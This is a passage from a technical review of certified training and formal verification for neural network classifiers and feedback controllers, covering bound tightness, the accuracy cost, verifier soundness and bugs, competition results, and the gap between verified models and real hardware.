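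One version estimates the gradient from pairs of opposite random changes, as Wang and Zhu do for controllers. With it, CROWN's bounds beat intervals in all four settings. Compared with intervals using ordinary gradients, the smoothed method did better when the permitted pixel changes were small (91.5% versus 91.2% on digits and 39.0% versus 37.7% on photographs) and worse when they were large (74.3% versus 77.2% and 22.2% versus 25.7%). The comparison is slightly uneven because the smoothed runs started from networks already trained on attacks.

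A version that needs less computation averages the gradients at two randomly changed copies of the network. With a wide five-layer network on photographs, it certified 59.3% of images, compared with 56.4% for a leading interval-based method. On a narrower network, CROWN's bounds beat plain intervals by 53.2% to 45.4% even without smoothing, so the paradox depends on the network as well as the method. Jovanović and colleagues evaluated each network with the method that had trained it, but Balauca and colleagues used the same complete verifier for all of them. They could not try the largest standard network, because computing CROWN's bounds for it takes too long, and they acknowledge that the paradox may have causes they do not address.

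Smoothing has not replaced interval bounds, which *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (De Palma, 2026) still describes as the method of choice for training. The leading methods now combine interval bounds with a search for bad inputs. The combined loss is no longer a proven bound on the worst case, so a separate verifier has to supply the proof afterwards.

### What the bound costs in accuracy

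In *CTBENCH*, Mao, Balauca and Vechev (2024) retrained the main methods under equal conditions, with more careful tuning than in most of the original papers. Almost all the methods improved, and the reported advantage of newer methods over plain intervals shrank. The table shows some of the CIFAR-10 results for pixel changes of up to 2/255. An image counts in the last two columns only if the network also classifies the unchanged image correctly.

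| Training | Correct, unchanged images | Correct under attack | Proved correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 91.3% | not reported | not reported |
| On attacks | 88.7% | 72.4% | about 0% |
| On interval bounds | 67.5% | 56.1% | 56.0% |
| On a mix of both | 78.8% | 67.7% | 64.4% |

The true share of robust images lies between the last two columns. For the mixed method it is at least 64.4%, and for intervals alone it is at most 56.1%. The mixed method therefore produced a network that is certainly more robust, although its loss put less weight on the bound. No such conclusion is possible for the network trained on attacks, whose true share could be anywhere from about 0% to 72.4%. (The figure of about 0% is itself a rough estimate, since the verifier tried ten images and could not settle any of them within 1,000 seconds each.)

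The certified networks are less accurate under attack mostly because they are less accurate on ordinary images. Among the images that each network classified correctly without an attack, the label stayed correct under attack 82% of the time after training on attacks, 83% after training on intervals and 86% after mixed training.

De Palma reports the same trade-off for pairs of networks with the same architecture. In each pair, the teacher trained on attacks, and the student trained on a mixed loss while also learning to imitate the teacher's internal features. With the same pixel changes on CIFAR-10, the teacher classified 88.2% of unchanged images correctly and 73.3% under attack, but a verifier could verify only 1.2% of a 500-image sample. The student scored 81.6%, 70.7% and 64.4% on the same three measures. Imitating a teacher raised average accuracy on unchanged images by about 2 percentage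 points, which recovered only part of the lost accuracy.

The accuracy falls because interval bounds are tight only for networks whose weights satisfy strong constraints, and training pushes the weights towards those constraints. Mao and colleagues measure tightness as the width of the best possible bound divided by the width of the interval bound, using a simplified version of the network near each image. A ratio close to 1 means that the interval bound is nearly exact. When the permitted pixel changes were small, the networks with the most proofs had ratios close to 0, so making the training bound as exact as possible was a poor way to get proofs from a stronger verifier. The pattern was less clear with larger pixel changes.

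How much accuracy is lost depends on how hard the task is. On handwritten digits with small pixel changes, one certified method reached 99.2% accuracy, compared with 99.5% after ordinary training. It also did almost as well under attack as the best network trained on attacks.

### How far this carries over to controllers

Controllers trained with CROWN can have the same jumps and high sensitivity, because these come from the bounds rather than the images. The problem should be smaller, since controllers have far fewer units and splitting the state region leaves fewer units undecided. Balauca and colleagues suggest that their more compute-intensive methods may suit small safety-critical networks, such as those for aircraft control. A controller with eight units per layer would be a much easier test than the image networks, the largest of which have over 13 million weights.

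The success of plain intervals with image classifiers probably does not carry over to feedback controllers. A classifier makes one decision, and the verifier checks only a small neighbourhood around each image. A feedback controller acts repeatedly on a state that its earlier actions have changed, and intervals do not track how each correction depends on that state. Splitting the input region is practical for a quadrotor with six state variables, but not for a photograph with 3,072 pixel values.

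A partial verification result is also less useful for a controller than for an image classifier. Proofs that cover 64% of cases may be useful for a classifier, but a controller may still crash from a starting state they don't cover.

Training for verifiability can lower a controller's reward, much as it lowers a classifier's accuracy, but the evidence is mixed. Wu and colleagues' controllers earned clearly less reward than the alternatives in only one of five tasks. The classifier results therefore justify measuring the loss of reward in each case, but they don't reliably predict its size.

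### Three numbers to log during training

The total loss is a poor indicator of progress. Chaudhury and colleagues stopped training their drone controller at a loss of 2,382, and by then none of its reachable boxes touched an obstacle. The loss was still large because it also penalised speed, distance from the goal and the volume of the boxes. Logging the certified bound, the attack value and task performance at regular intervals is more informative.

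The bound, the attack and the performance measure all need fixed conditions. The bound should come from the same boxes and verifier settings every time. The attack should use new random starting points and more search steps than the attack used in the training loss. The performance measure should cover speed and progress as well as reward.

| Bound | Attack value | Performance | Likely explanation | What to check |
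|---|---|---|---|---|
| falls | steady | steady | less slack | attempt a full proof |
| falls | falls | steady | safer behaviour | whether the new bound is below the old attack value |
| falls | falls | drops | more caution, or a vehicle that barely moves | speed and distance covered |
| falls | rises | steady | worse behaviour, or a more effective attack | how the old controller handles the new bad states |
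| rises | falls | steady | safer behaviour that is harder to bound, or bad states that are harder to find | finer boxes and a longer attack |
| rises | rises | improves | performance gained at the expense of safety | the weight on the bound |

These explanations are likely but not certain, because the true violation v can lie anywhere between the attack value and the bound. We can be sure that v has changed only if the old and new ranges do not overlap, and during training the ranges usually overlap. Letting the verifier split the boxes for much longer at a few checkpoints is therefore worthwhile, because it brings the bound closer to v.

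From one checkpoint to the next, the attack value can rise while the bound falls because the search for bad inputs has improved, even if the controller has not got worse. Mao and colleagues found that certified training leaves fewer ReLU units that switch on or off when the input changes slightly. In one setting, it left about a third as many as a leading form of attack training. The loss is then smoother, so a gradient search finds bad inputs more easily.

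Running the old controller from the newly found states can distinguish these cases. Suppose the attack value rises from 0.05 for the old controller to 0.12 for the new one. If the old controller also reaches a violation of 0.12 from the new state, the earlier attack missed it, and the old attack value should have been at least 0.12. If the old controller is safe there, the new one is worse in that state, although its worst case over the whole region may still be better.

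### The comparison that would test for added safety

The log of a training run can't show what would have happened without the bound. Finding that out requires training two groups of controllers with the same architecture, initial weights, plant and computing budget. One group would train on the task and on counterexamples, and the other would train on both of these and the certified bound. Each group would need many runs, since different random seeds can produce quite different controllers.

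The groups should perform equally well on the task. Otherwise, the bound could appear to improve safety only because it made the vehicles slower, which a lower speed limit would do more easily. Experimenters could train each group at several settings of its loss weights and compare controllers that earn nearly the same reward. They could also train a third group with an ordinary penalty on large network weights in place of the bound, to test whether any smoothing of the network has the same effect.

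Training on CROWN's bounds reduces their slack, so a comparison that uses CROWN would favour the controllers trained on it. A complete verifier with a time limit would also favour them, because it would finish more of their proofs. Counting proofs is therefore the wrong measure of safety. It is fairer to run the verifier and a strong attack on each controller until the gap between the bound and the attack value is smaller than the difference of interest, and then compare the resulting ranges for the worst-case violation. If training on the bound only removed slack, the worst-case violations would be about equal and only the verification times would differ.

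The last part of the comparison tests both groups on hazards that were absent from training, such as new obstacle positions, gusts or delayed measurements. The certified controllers could have smaller violations of the trained property and still handle these hazards no better than the other group.

No published study appears to have made this comparison in full, though a lesser-known one may exist. Wendl and colleagues come close in some respects. They compare their controllers with ones trained by standard reinforcement learning and ones trained on attacks, and they check them with several verifiers. In a navigation task with small measurement errors, sampled trajectories of the standard controller hit an obstacle that their own controller is proven to avoid. The two controllers therefore differ in behaviour, not just in how loose their bounds are. But the standard controller was not trained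 against such errors, so the example does not show that training with enclosures did more than training on a good attack would have done.

Wu and colleagues' controllers for a car that avoids moving obstacles also seem somewhat safer, since they failed less often than the alternatives in sampled tests and earned at least as much reward. However, the method also lengthened the horizon gradually and used several specialised controllers, so the bound may not explain all of the improvement. The tests also checked the same property that the controllers were trained on.

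The closest evidence on hazards outside training again comes from classifiers. Mao and colleagues tested their digit classifiers on 15 kinds of corruption that none of the networks had seen, such as stripes and changes in brightness. Certified training helped a great deal with some corruptions and hurt considerably with others, and networks with more proofs did not consistently handle them better.

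## Checking that the final proof is sound

So far we have assumed that the certified bound b is at least as large as the true worst-case violation v. If the verifier is wrong, a controller can have a bound below zero and still fly the drone into the obstacle. A proof holds for the controller on the real drone only if the verifier's method is correct, its code implements that method correctly, and its arithmetic agrees with the arithmetic on the drone's computer.

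### Method, code and arithmetic

A verification method is sound if its mathematics is correct. For example, CROWN's lower line for an undecided ReLU can have any slope from 0 to 1. With a slope of 1.5, the line would be at 1.5 when y = 1, above the ReLU's output of 1, and the resulting bounds would be false. Other researchers can find a mistake like this by reading the published proof.

Mistakes in the code are harder to find. Zhou and colleagues point out that a verifier with a rigorous design can still produce false results because of bugs in its implementation. Verifiers contain separate rules for dozens of network operations, and an error in the rule for one operation has no effect until someone verifies a network that uses that operation.

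The arithmetic matters because the usual proofs treat weights and states as real numbers, while computers round after each operation. *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) illustrates this with short sums. The sum 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ is 1 in double precision but 0 in single precision, which has too few digits to store 2²⁴ + 1. The order of operations can also change the result. In double precision, 2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³ gives 0, while 2⁵³ − 2⁵³ + 1 gives 1. Hardware that adds numbers in parallel may change the order from one run to the next, so the same network can return slightly different outputs for the same input.

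Szász and colleagues prove that a verifier can correctly bound the real-number network and still fail to bound the deployed one. Running the verifier in exact arithmetic would not solve this, because the proof would still be about the real-number network. They also show that someone could deliberately build a network that passes verification and misbehaves once deployed.

Rounding probably has little effect for an honestly trained controller with a few small layers. Single precision keeps about seven significant digits, so unless large numbers cancel, rounding changes the action by roughly a millionth of its size. Errors in the plant model are usually much larger. Rounding matters more where the proof has almost no margin, such as near the equilibrium in a Lyapunov proof, where the required decrease in V shrinks towards zero.

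### Why training bounds may be unsound

Only the final proof has to be sound. The number in the training loss affects which weights training finds, but the proof that those weights are safe does not rely on it.

According to Balauca and colleagues, the leading methods for training image classifiers on verification bounds deliberately put "artificial unsoundness" into their interval bounds. A tighter, unsound estimate reduces the network's accuracy less than a looser, sound one.

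One way to make such an estimate is to mix the bound with the attack value. Suppose a controller has an attack value of −0.2, a true violation of 0.1 and a certified bound of 0.3. A loss that gives the bound a weight of 0.3 and the attack value a weight of 0.7 works with

0.3 × 0.3 + 0.7 × (−0.2) = −0.05.

The estimate is negative although the controller is unsafe, so training may stop too early. The final verifier then calculates its own bound. If that bound is sound, it is at least 0.1, and the verifier rejects the controller. The mistake wastes a training run but does no other harm.

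One benchmark in the 2026 verification competition consists of questions about six classifiers trained with a mixed loss of this kind. In their report on the competition, Ladner and colleagues say the benchmark's designer ran α,β-CROWN on 60,000 questions about these networks, with a limit of 1,000 seconds each. It left 2,994 unsettled, about 5%. For one network trained on small colour photographs, it proved that 66% of test images keep their correct label under any permitted change, and the soundness of that result depends on α,β-CROWN, not on the training loss.

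This separation works only if the error stays out of the final verification. An unsound estimate in the loss is harmless because the verifier never uses it. A bug in a library shared by the training program and the verifier is more serious because the final check repeats the mistake.

### False proofs from established verifiers

A false proof is hard to recognise when nobody knows the right answer. In the 2023 competition, the verifier Marabou reported proofs for every question in a benchmark of vision transformers, a type of image network, and no other tool found a counterexample. The organisers later found that Marabou's results were unsound because of problems in how it used an external solver.

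SoundnessBench avoids this problem because it includes 206 cases with planted counterexamples, spread over 26 small networks, and any proof that a verifier reports for one of these cases is false. Zhou and colleagues tested four verifiers, two of them with two ways of splitting the problem and one in two versions. The counts below follow from their published percentages.

| Verifier | Cases supported | False proofs | Networks affected |
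|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN, splitting on units | 206 | 10 | 2 |
| α,β-CROWN, splitting on inputs | 206 | 7 | 2 |
| NeuralSAT, splitting on units | 206 | 10 | 2 |
| NeuralSAT, splitting on inputs | 206 | 4 | 2 |
| Marabou, 2023 version | 206 | 29 | 3 |
| Marabou, 2024 version | 186 | 0 | 0 |
| PyRAT | 186 | 0 | 0 |

The false proofs from α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT had the same cause. Both verifiers compute bounds with the auto_LiRPA library, which researchers also use to train controllers. The affected networks contain average pooling, which slides a window across a grid of numbers and averages the numbers inside it at each step. The library computed bounds as if the window always moved by its own width, so when a network's windows overlapped or left gaps, it gave wrong bounds without warning.

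The library's developers used the test cases to fix the bug, and both verifiers have adopted the fix. The bug would not have affected a controller with a few ordinary layers, which has no pooling, but it might have affected one that steers from camera images. Marabou's developers suspect a fault in the interaction with an external solver, but the specific cause is still unknown.

Searching for bad inputs would not have exposed these false proofs. Zhou and colleagues kept only counterexamples that strong attacks had missed, including an attack with 1,000 random starts and 5,000 steps from each. In one of the pooling networks, moving a planted counterexample by an average of 0.00026 was enough to correct the network's answer, so the unsafe regions were probably very small.

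PyRAT's clean record is encouraging but limited evidence that it is sound. Each question had a time limit of 100 seconds, and a verifier that runs out of time can't give a wrong answer. On questions about the same networks with no planted counterexample, PyRAT often proved fewer than α,β-CROWN, for instance 25% against 45% on the simplest convolutional networks.

### Wrong answers in the 2026 competition

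The competition gives 10 points for a correct answer, deducts 150 for a wrong one and gives none for "unknown" or a timeout. Answering therefore raises a tool's expected score if its chance of being right is above 93.75%, since 0.9375 × 10 = 0.0625 × 150. A 94% chance that a proof is correct is too low to justify accepting a flight controller, even though the penalty is heavy for a contest.

When tools give conflicting results, the one that reports a violation must supply a counterexample. In earlier years, the organisers accepted counterexamples that met the conditions only to within a small tolerance. A property can be true as written but false once its conditions are relaxed, so one tool could prove a property while another "refuted" it, and both would count as correct.

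In 2026, a counterexample's input had to lie exactly within the permitted region. The organisers then ran the network on that input with fixed software. If the output violated the property without any tolerance, the counterexample was correct and any tool that had reported a proof lost 150 points. If the output violated it only within a tolerance of 0.0001, the tool that found the counterexample still got full points, but tools that had reported a proof were not penalised. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that the reference output is also rounded, so borderline verdicts may still depend on the software.

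Eight of the 13 tools gave a total of 1,135 wrong answers on the competition's main set of benchmarks. The total includes claimed violations without a valid counterexample, so not every wrong answer is a false proof. Agate, a new tool, gave 955 of the wrong answers, and its developer reports a last-minute bug in the code that writes out counterexamples. NeuralSAT gave 94, nnenum 58, SuperSimple 14, Act 10, SobolBox 2, and CORA and α,β-CROWN 1 each. Of these other 180, 140 came from NeuralSAT and nnenum on a single benchmark of small sentence classifiers.

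The count could also be too low, because a false proof counts as wrong only if some tool finds a counterexample. In 2026, Act reported proofs for all 200 questions in the vision transformer benchmark from 2023, while the next best tool, α,β-CROWN, reported proofs for 123. Act received full marks because nobody found a counterexample. Act may have made a real advance, but the benchmark's designers had removed most of the questions for which an attack could find a counterexample. They warn that the benchmark may not reveal unsound verifiers.

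SobolBox estimates a network's range of outputs from samples and optimisation, and its developer states that its safety claims are unsound. It still got credit for 204 "verified" properties, because the competition counts a proof as correct if no other tool contradicts it.

### How selection multiplies rare errors

A verifier that rarely gives false proofs can still produce many unsafe acceptances if most of the controllers it examines are unsafe. Suppose engineers train 100,000 candidate controllers for a difficult task and 1% are safe. The verifier proves half of the safe ones and falsely proves 0.1% of the unsafe ones. It then accepts

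- 500 of the 1,000 safe controllers
- 99 of the 99,000 unsafe controllers.

Of the 599 accepted controllers, 99 (about 17%) are unsafe, even though the verifier accepts only one in every thousand unsafe controllers. If engineers need just one controller and retrain until one passes, that controller also has about a 17% chance of being unsafe.

In general, if p is the share of candidates that are safe, c the share of safe ones that the verifier proves and f the share of unsafe ones that it falsely proves, the unsafe share of accepted controllers is

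f(1 − p) / (f(1 − p) + cp).

The next table keeps c at 50% and varies the other two.

| Safe candidates | False proofs for 0.01% of unsafe ones | 0.1% | 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.02% | 0.2% | 2% |
| 10% | 0.2% | 1.8% | 15% |
| 1% | 1.9% | 17% | 66% |
| 0.1% | 17% | 67% | 95% |

Certified training can reduce this risk by making more of the candidates safe and more of the safe ones provable. Searching for counterexamples before verification also helps. If the search removed 95% of the unsafe candidates and none of the safe ones, the 17% would fall to about 1%.

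All these rates are invented, and the calculation assumes that every unsafe controller has the same chance of a false proof, independently of the others. Real errors tend to cluster. α,β-CROWN with splitting on units gave false proofs for all nine counterexamples planted in one of the average-pooling networks, but for none of the ten planted in another. Engineers who train thousands of controllers of one type may therefore have either no false proofs or many. If the verifier falsely proved every unsafe candidate in the example, more than 99% of the accepted controllers would be unsafe, and running the same verifier again would not help.

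Clustering also makes searching first less useful. The candidates that survive the search have bad states that are hard to find, and they could be more likely than average to get a false proof.

### Whether gradient descent finds verifier errors

The selection calculation assumes that false proofs occur by chance. But if the training bound contains the same error as the final verifier, gradient descent may move the weights towards values for which that error produces a false proof.

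Suppose that the code mishandles one part of a controller and that w is the weight on that part. In this invented example, the true violation and the slack are

v = 0.2 + 0.1w and s = 0.1 − 0.3w,

so the reported bound is b = 0.3 − 0.2w. At w = 0 the bound is sound, since it is 0.3 and the violation is 0.2. Descent raises w because this lowers b. At w = 1.5 the bound reaches zero and the verifier accepts the controller, but the violation has grown to 0.35. Each step followed the gradient correctly, and the run ended with a worse controller and a false proof.

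This can happen only if the error changes smoothly with the weights and the training program computes its bounds with the faulty code. If a bug appears suddenly under rare conditions, there may be no gradient towards it. If it exists only in the final verifier, such as in an external solver, the training loss contains no information about it. Training can then reach the error only by chance. However, engineers who adjust the architecture and settings until verification succeeds are also selecting for the error.

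Gradient descent can reduce the loss very little by exploiting rounding errors, because they are so small. The loss that Shi and colleagues use also becomes zero once the bound is below −0.0001, so it doesn't reward lowering the bound further.

Evidence from real systems does not show how often gradient descent finds errors. Nobody trained the SoundnessBench networks against a verifier's bounds, so their false proofs show that errors can occur without optimisation towards them. The vertical take-off aircraft is more suggestive, because the counterexample-guided training that Wu and co-authors reported in 2023 stopped working once Yang and colleagues corrected the error in its implementation.

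The original success therefore depended on the error, though this does not show that gradient descent moved towards it. The error may have made the problem easier. An error like this in the equations of the aircraft can produce a proof that is valid for a different aircraft, while one in the code that checks the stability condition can make the proof false.

The values already logged during training allow a simple check of the verifier. Apart from rounding, a sound verifier's bound is never below the attack value, the violation found by searching for bad states. In the example with the weight w, a search at w = 1.5 might find a violation of 0.3 while the bound is zero, which would prove that the verifier is wrong. The search has to run the controller itself and not reuse the code that computes the bounds. If the search finds no violation above the bound, the verifier may still be unsound,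 since the bad states may be hard to find.

### Remedies and what they cost

#### Tests with known answers

The easiest precaution is to run the verifier on problems with known answers whenever its code or the type of network changes. SoundnessBench and SAT ReLU both provide such problems. SAT ReLU consists of 100 logic puzzles converted into small networks, half of which have a counterexample. SuperSimple, a deliberately basic tool built on auto_LiRPA, gave 14 wrong answers on SAT ReLU in 2026.

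Act's developers use a related check. They run a network on sample inputs and compare each intermediate value with the range the verifier calculated for it. A value outside its range reveals a bug and indicates which layer to examine. The check takes little computation and works on the engineers' own controller, but it misses errors that affect only inputs outside the sample.

#### A second verifier

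A second verifier can catch errors in the first if the two do not share the faulty code. Suppose the second also falsely proves 0.1% of unsafe controllers safe, independently of the first, and proves 80% of the safe controllers that the first has proved. If engineers accept only controllers that pass both, the unsafe share falls from 17% to about 0.02%. But if both verifiers have the same bug and make the same mistakes, the unsafe share rises to about 20%, because the second rejects some safe controllers and no unsafe ones. α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT are separate programs from different groups, but both relied on auto_LiRPA, so their agreement about the pooling networks was no evidence that the proofs were correct.

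Engineers who want a second verifier to check a controller's proof may have few to choose from. One competition benchmark tests the Lyapunov stability of a controller trained with Shi and colleagues' method, with a small neural network as the model of the quadrotor. α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck settled all 80 questions, with 68 proofs and 12 counterexamples. No other tool produced a proof. Vibecheck's developers created it in two months with an AI coding assistant, and it finished second overall in the competition with no recorded wrong answers. Engineers who use it as a second opinion should first check how much code and method it shares with α,β-CROWN.

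Requiring a second verifier to confirm the proof takes more computing time and rejects safe controllers that only one verifier can prove safe. The second verifier also needs its own translation of the controller, plant and property, which takes work but can expose mistakes in the first translation.

#### Independently checked proofs

A verifier can also write out its proof for a separate program to check. For branch and bound, the proof could be the final boxes and the slopes of the lines used in each. The checker would confirm that the boxes cover the whole region, recompute the bound on each box, and confirm that it is zero or less. The checker does not have to search for good cuts or slopes, so it can be much shorter than the verifier and easier for people to inspect.

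This takes a lot of storage and computation because there are so many boxes. For the quadrotor with partial measurements, Shi and colleagues' verifier examined about 2.7 billion boxes. Each cut replaces one box with two, so roughly half of the boxes examined would be final boxes. Storing the edges of 1.35 billion boxes in eight dimensions would take about 170 gigabytes in double precision, before adding any slopes. The checker could instead rebuild the boxes from a much smaller record of the cuts, but it would still have to recompute more than a billion bounds.

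Zhou and colleagues note that existing proof-producing verifiers depend on a particular base verifier, so engineers cannot simply add proof output to whichever tool they use. Ladner and colleagues describe proofs for every safety claim as a longer-term goal for the competition.

A checked proof removes the need to trust the verifier's search, but the checker can have bugs, as proof assistants have had. The checker also cannot detect a mistake in the equations or the property it is given.

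#### Outward rounding

A verifier can protect its bounds from rounding errors by rounding the lower end of every range down and the upper end up, so that each range still contains the exact real-number result. This loosens the bounds slightly and may slow the calculation or require different hardware. PyRAT's developers claim this kind of protection for calculations on ordinary processors, and describe graphics processors separately as a way to handle larger networks. PyRAT competed on a machine without a graphics processor in 2025 (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*) and on one with a graphics processor in 2026.

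Outward rounding alone does not guarantee that the bounds contain the deployed network's output. Szász and colleagues show that, for sums, interval bounds contain the deployed result if the verifier uses the same number format and the order of additions that gives the smallest or largest value is known. This is hard to determine when the order varies between runs, and they know of no verifier that is sound in that setting.

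Controllers have an advantage here because they are small. Engineers can compile the network so that it always performs the same operations in the same order, and give the verifier that order and the number format. This may slow the controller by ruling out some parallel calculation, but a network with eight units per layer loses little speed. Another option is fixed-point arithmetic, which keeps a set number of digits after the point and has rounding errors that engineers can bound in advance.

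The final check can also leave a margin by requiring the bound to be below −0.001, say, instead of zero. This covers rounding in the controller if rounding provably never changes the violation by more than 0.001. A larger margin covers larger errors, but fewer controllers will pass, or the certified region will have to be smaller.

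## Testing the controller outside the model it was verified on

A sound proof shows that the controller meets its property in the equations that engineers gave the verifier. A real vehicle follows those equations only approximately. It may have a worn motor, a sensor that misreads shiny surfaces or a delay that the equations omit. Training can widen the gap between how the controller performs in the model and on the vehicle, because the optimiser selects controllers only by how well they do in the model.

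### How an optimiser comes to depend on model errors

The one-weight controller, u = −ax, shows how this happens. In its model the best weight is a = 1, which brings the point to zero in one step. Suppose the real motor responds one step late:

xₖ₊₁ = xₖ − a·xₖ₋₁.

If the point starts at 1, the controller with a = 1 now produces the positions 1, 1, 0, −1, −1, 0, 1, 1, repeating forever. With a = 0.5 the positions are 1, 1, 0.5, 0, −0.25, −0.25, −0.125, and the point settles at zero. Training on an exact bound would move a from 0.5 to 1, and the loss would fall at every step while the real system got worse.

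If v is the worst-case violation in the model and m is the amount that model errors add to it, the real worst case is v + m. The loss includes v, through the bound, but not m. A change that lowers v by 0.1 and raises m by 0.3 therefore counts as an improvement, even though it raises the real worst case by 0.2.

Much smaller errors can matter too, because they accumulate. Let e be the largest error that the model makes in one step, and let L be the closed loop's growth factor, the most by which one step can multiply the distance between two nearby states. After one step the real state is at most e from the predicted one. The next step multiplies that distance by at most L and adds another e. After K steps the deviation can reach

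e + eL + … + eLᴷ⁻¹ = e(Lᴷ − 1)/(L − 1).

With e = 0.001, L = 1.1 and K = 50, this is about 1.16, more than twice the radius of the obstacle in the drone example. With L = 0.9 it never exceeds 0.01. These are upper limits, since real errors partly cancel unless they all point in the same direction.

Training can change L, because L depends on the controller. Penalties on the size of reachable sets favour controllers that bring nearby trajectories together, which lowers L and may make the vehicle more tolerant of small model errors. They do not protect against large errors. For example, the controller with a = 1 has L = 0 in its model, but the delay can shift the position by a whole unit in a single step.

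### Valid proofs and real crashes

The most informative hardware test, and one of the oldest, is in *Case Study* (2019), in which Ivanov and colleagues trained neural networks to steer a small racing car around a corner in a hallway. The networks received readings from a LiDAR, a sensor that measures distance with laser beams. The property to be verified was that the car would stay at least 0.3 metres from both walls for seven seconds. Twelve of the controllers used 21 beams, and the verifier proved the property for seven of those twelve. None of the controllers was trained on a verifier's bounds.

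The researchers then tested all 12 controllers in a real hallway with the same dimensions, ten times each. The LiDAR model left out reflections. When a beam bounces off a shiny surface, the real sensor registers open space where there is a wall. They therefore ran the tests once with most shiny surfaces covered and once with the hallway as it was. The table groups the results by the reinforcement learning algorithm that trained the controllers, DDPG or TD3. A run counts as safe if the car did not hit a wall, a weaker requirement than the one in the proof.

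| Controllers | Safe runs, surfaces covered | Safe runs, unmodified hallway |
|---|---|---|
| 2 from DDPG, with proof | 18 of 20 | 2 of 20 |
| 4 from DDPG, without proof | 36 of 40 | 20 of 40 |
| 5 from TD3, with proof | 46 of 50 | 45 of 50 |
| 1 from TD3, without proof | 9 of 10 | 9 of 10 |

In the covered hallway, controllers with a proof drove safely in 91% of runs and those without one in 90%. These figures do not support Ivanov and colleagues' conclusion that verification results correlate strongly with safe driving. In the unmodified hallway, the training algorithm mattered far more than the proof, and the two DDPG controllers with proofs did worse than the four without.

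The difficulty of the proof was more informative. The verifier split the range of starting positions into pieces, which could be 0.5 centimetres for the five TD3 controllers but had to be 0.2 centimetres for the two DDPG controllers. The researchers took this as a sign that the DDPG controllers were sensitive to small changes in the input, and both failed badly when beams went missing. A controller that is easier to verify may therefore cope better with errors that the model omits, although the training algorithm could explain both differences here.

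A simple simulation would have shown beforehand that the controllers could fail on the real car. When the researchers deleted five beams at random near the corner, the four controllers they simulated were safe in 24%, 51%, 75% and 83% of runs. On the real car, the same four were safe in 0, 4, 9 and 9 runs out of ten. However, the researchers could not train a controller that withstood the missing beams. A later paper, *Data-Driven Modeling and Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems* (2023), treats the reflections as adversarial noise and uses a classifier to model them for verification.

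### Proving the property for a set of disturbances

One way to handle model error is to include it in the property being verified, so that the verifier must prove the controller safe for every error in a given set. Fitting the controller to one particular error value then doesn't improve the optimiser's objective.

Junnarkar, Sonmez and Arcak (2026), in *Learning Neural Network Controllers with Certified Robust Performance via Adversarial Training*, add two quantities to the plant. One is an outside disturbance d with a known limit, such as a push. The other, w, is the effect of an unknown error in the model, about which engineers know only a limit on its size. As in the Lyapunov condition, V is a trained energy-like function and ρ a threshold. For every state x with V(x) ≤ ρ, and for every permitted d and w, the next state x′ must satisfy

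V(x′) ≤ ρ and V(x′) − V(x) ≤ s(d, y).

The condition V(x′) ≤ ρ keeps the system in the certified region whatever the disturbance does. The other condition limits performance. Here y is the deviation that engineers want to keep small, and one choice of s is γ²|d|² − |y|². Adding up this inequality over all steps gives

sum of |y|² ≤ V(x₀) + γ² × sum of |d|².

Over a long run, the typical deviation is therefore at most γ times the typical disturbance.

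Both experiments test the method on a simulated inverted pendulum, which a motor has to hold upright. In one, an outside torque of up to 10% of the motor's limit acts on the pendulum. In the other, the motor's torque can differ from the command by up to 25% of that command, and the difference can change at every step. This covers, for example, a motor that is always a quarter too weak, but not one that responds late, because a late motor can deliver torque when the current command is zero.

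Junnarkar and colleagues use counterexample-guided training, so their loss contains no certified bound. They search for counterexamples across disturbances and model errors as well as states, and a term in the loss rewards a larger region. After training, α,β-CROWN searches for the largest region on which it can prove both conditions. The table gives the certified areas in the plane of the pendulum's angle and speed.

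| Method | Outside torque | Motor error |
|---|---|---|
| Older method, based on matrix inequalities | 0.16 | 0.80 |
| Same controller and V, with α,β-CROWN | 8.2 | 6.0 |
| After training V only | 10.8 | 7.1 |
| After training V and the controller | 12.5 | 8.1 |

The paper's main claim is that its certified region is 78 times as large as the older method's. Most of that gain came from the verifier, which certified a region 51 times as large before any training. Training V and the controller then enlarged the region by 52%. In the experiment with motor errors, training enlarged it by 35%.

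The performance guarantee is also weak for large disturbances. The experiment uses γ = 100 and disturbances of up to 0.075 newton-metres, so a constant push at the limit permits a typical deviation of 7.5, which as an angle in radians is more than a full turn. The bound on deviation is therefore informative only for small disturbances. For large ones, the useful guarantee is that the pendulum stays in the certified region.

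Whether the proof holds for a real system depends on how well the chosen set of disturbances covers the model's errors. A larger set covers more possible errors but usually shrinks the region that can be certified. These experiments also replace the pendulum's continuous motion with steps of 0.01 seconds, and the proof applies to the stepped version.

### Modelling what the camera sees

For a controller that steers from camera images, the model also has to include how each state looks. Nobody can write an equation that turns a car's position into an image under all conditions, so *Learning Vision-Based Neural Network Controllers with Semi-Probabilistic Safety Guarantees* (Ma, Wu and colleagues, 2026) trains a neural network to generate the images. The network takes the state and ten further numbers, each between −1 and 1, and produces a small grey image. The ten numbers stand for lighting,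 road texture and other things the state does not describe.

The verifier combines the generator, the controller and known equations of motion. From one starting state, it computes the reachable set over K steps for all values of the ten numbers. If that set contains no unsafe state, the starting state passes. Repeating this for N randomly drawn starting states gives a number of passes, M. With confidence 1 − δ, the probability that a new starting state is safe is at least

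M/N − √(ln(2/δ)/(2N)).

Ma and colleagues used 2,000 starting states and δ = 0.05, which makes the square root about 0.03. Even if all 2,000 states passed, the formula would guarantee a pass rate of only about 97%. A calculation designed for samples with no failures would guarantee 99.85% from the same data.

Verification proves that each passing state is safe for the generated images, but the estimated share of safe states is only probable. Both results assume that, for every real image, some choice of the ten numbers generates an image within a fixed distance of it. The researchers tested this assumption by searching for the closest generated match to each image in a test set, and they report the average error. Even if that average is small, the generator may fail to reproduce a few images, such as a road with the sun low behind it, and those may be the ones that cause a crash.

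For an aircraft taxiing on a runway, the generator's training images show positions up to 10 metres from the centre line, but the safety limit is 12.5 metres. Where a reachable set extends beyond 10 metres, the proof depends on images that the generator extrapolated beyond its training data.

To train the controller, they use a loss that they describe as a differentiable proxy for verification. If the verifier's lower and upper bounds on the vehicle's distance from the centre line are l and u, the safety loss is

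(|l| + |u|)/(K − 1).

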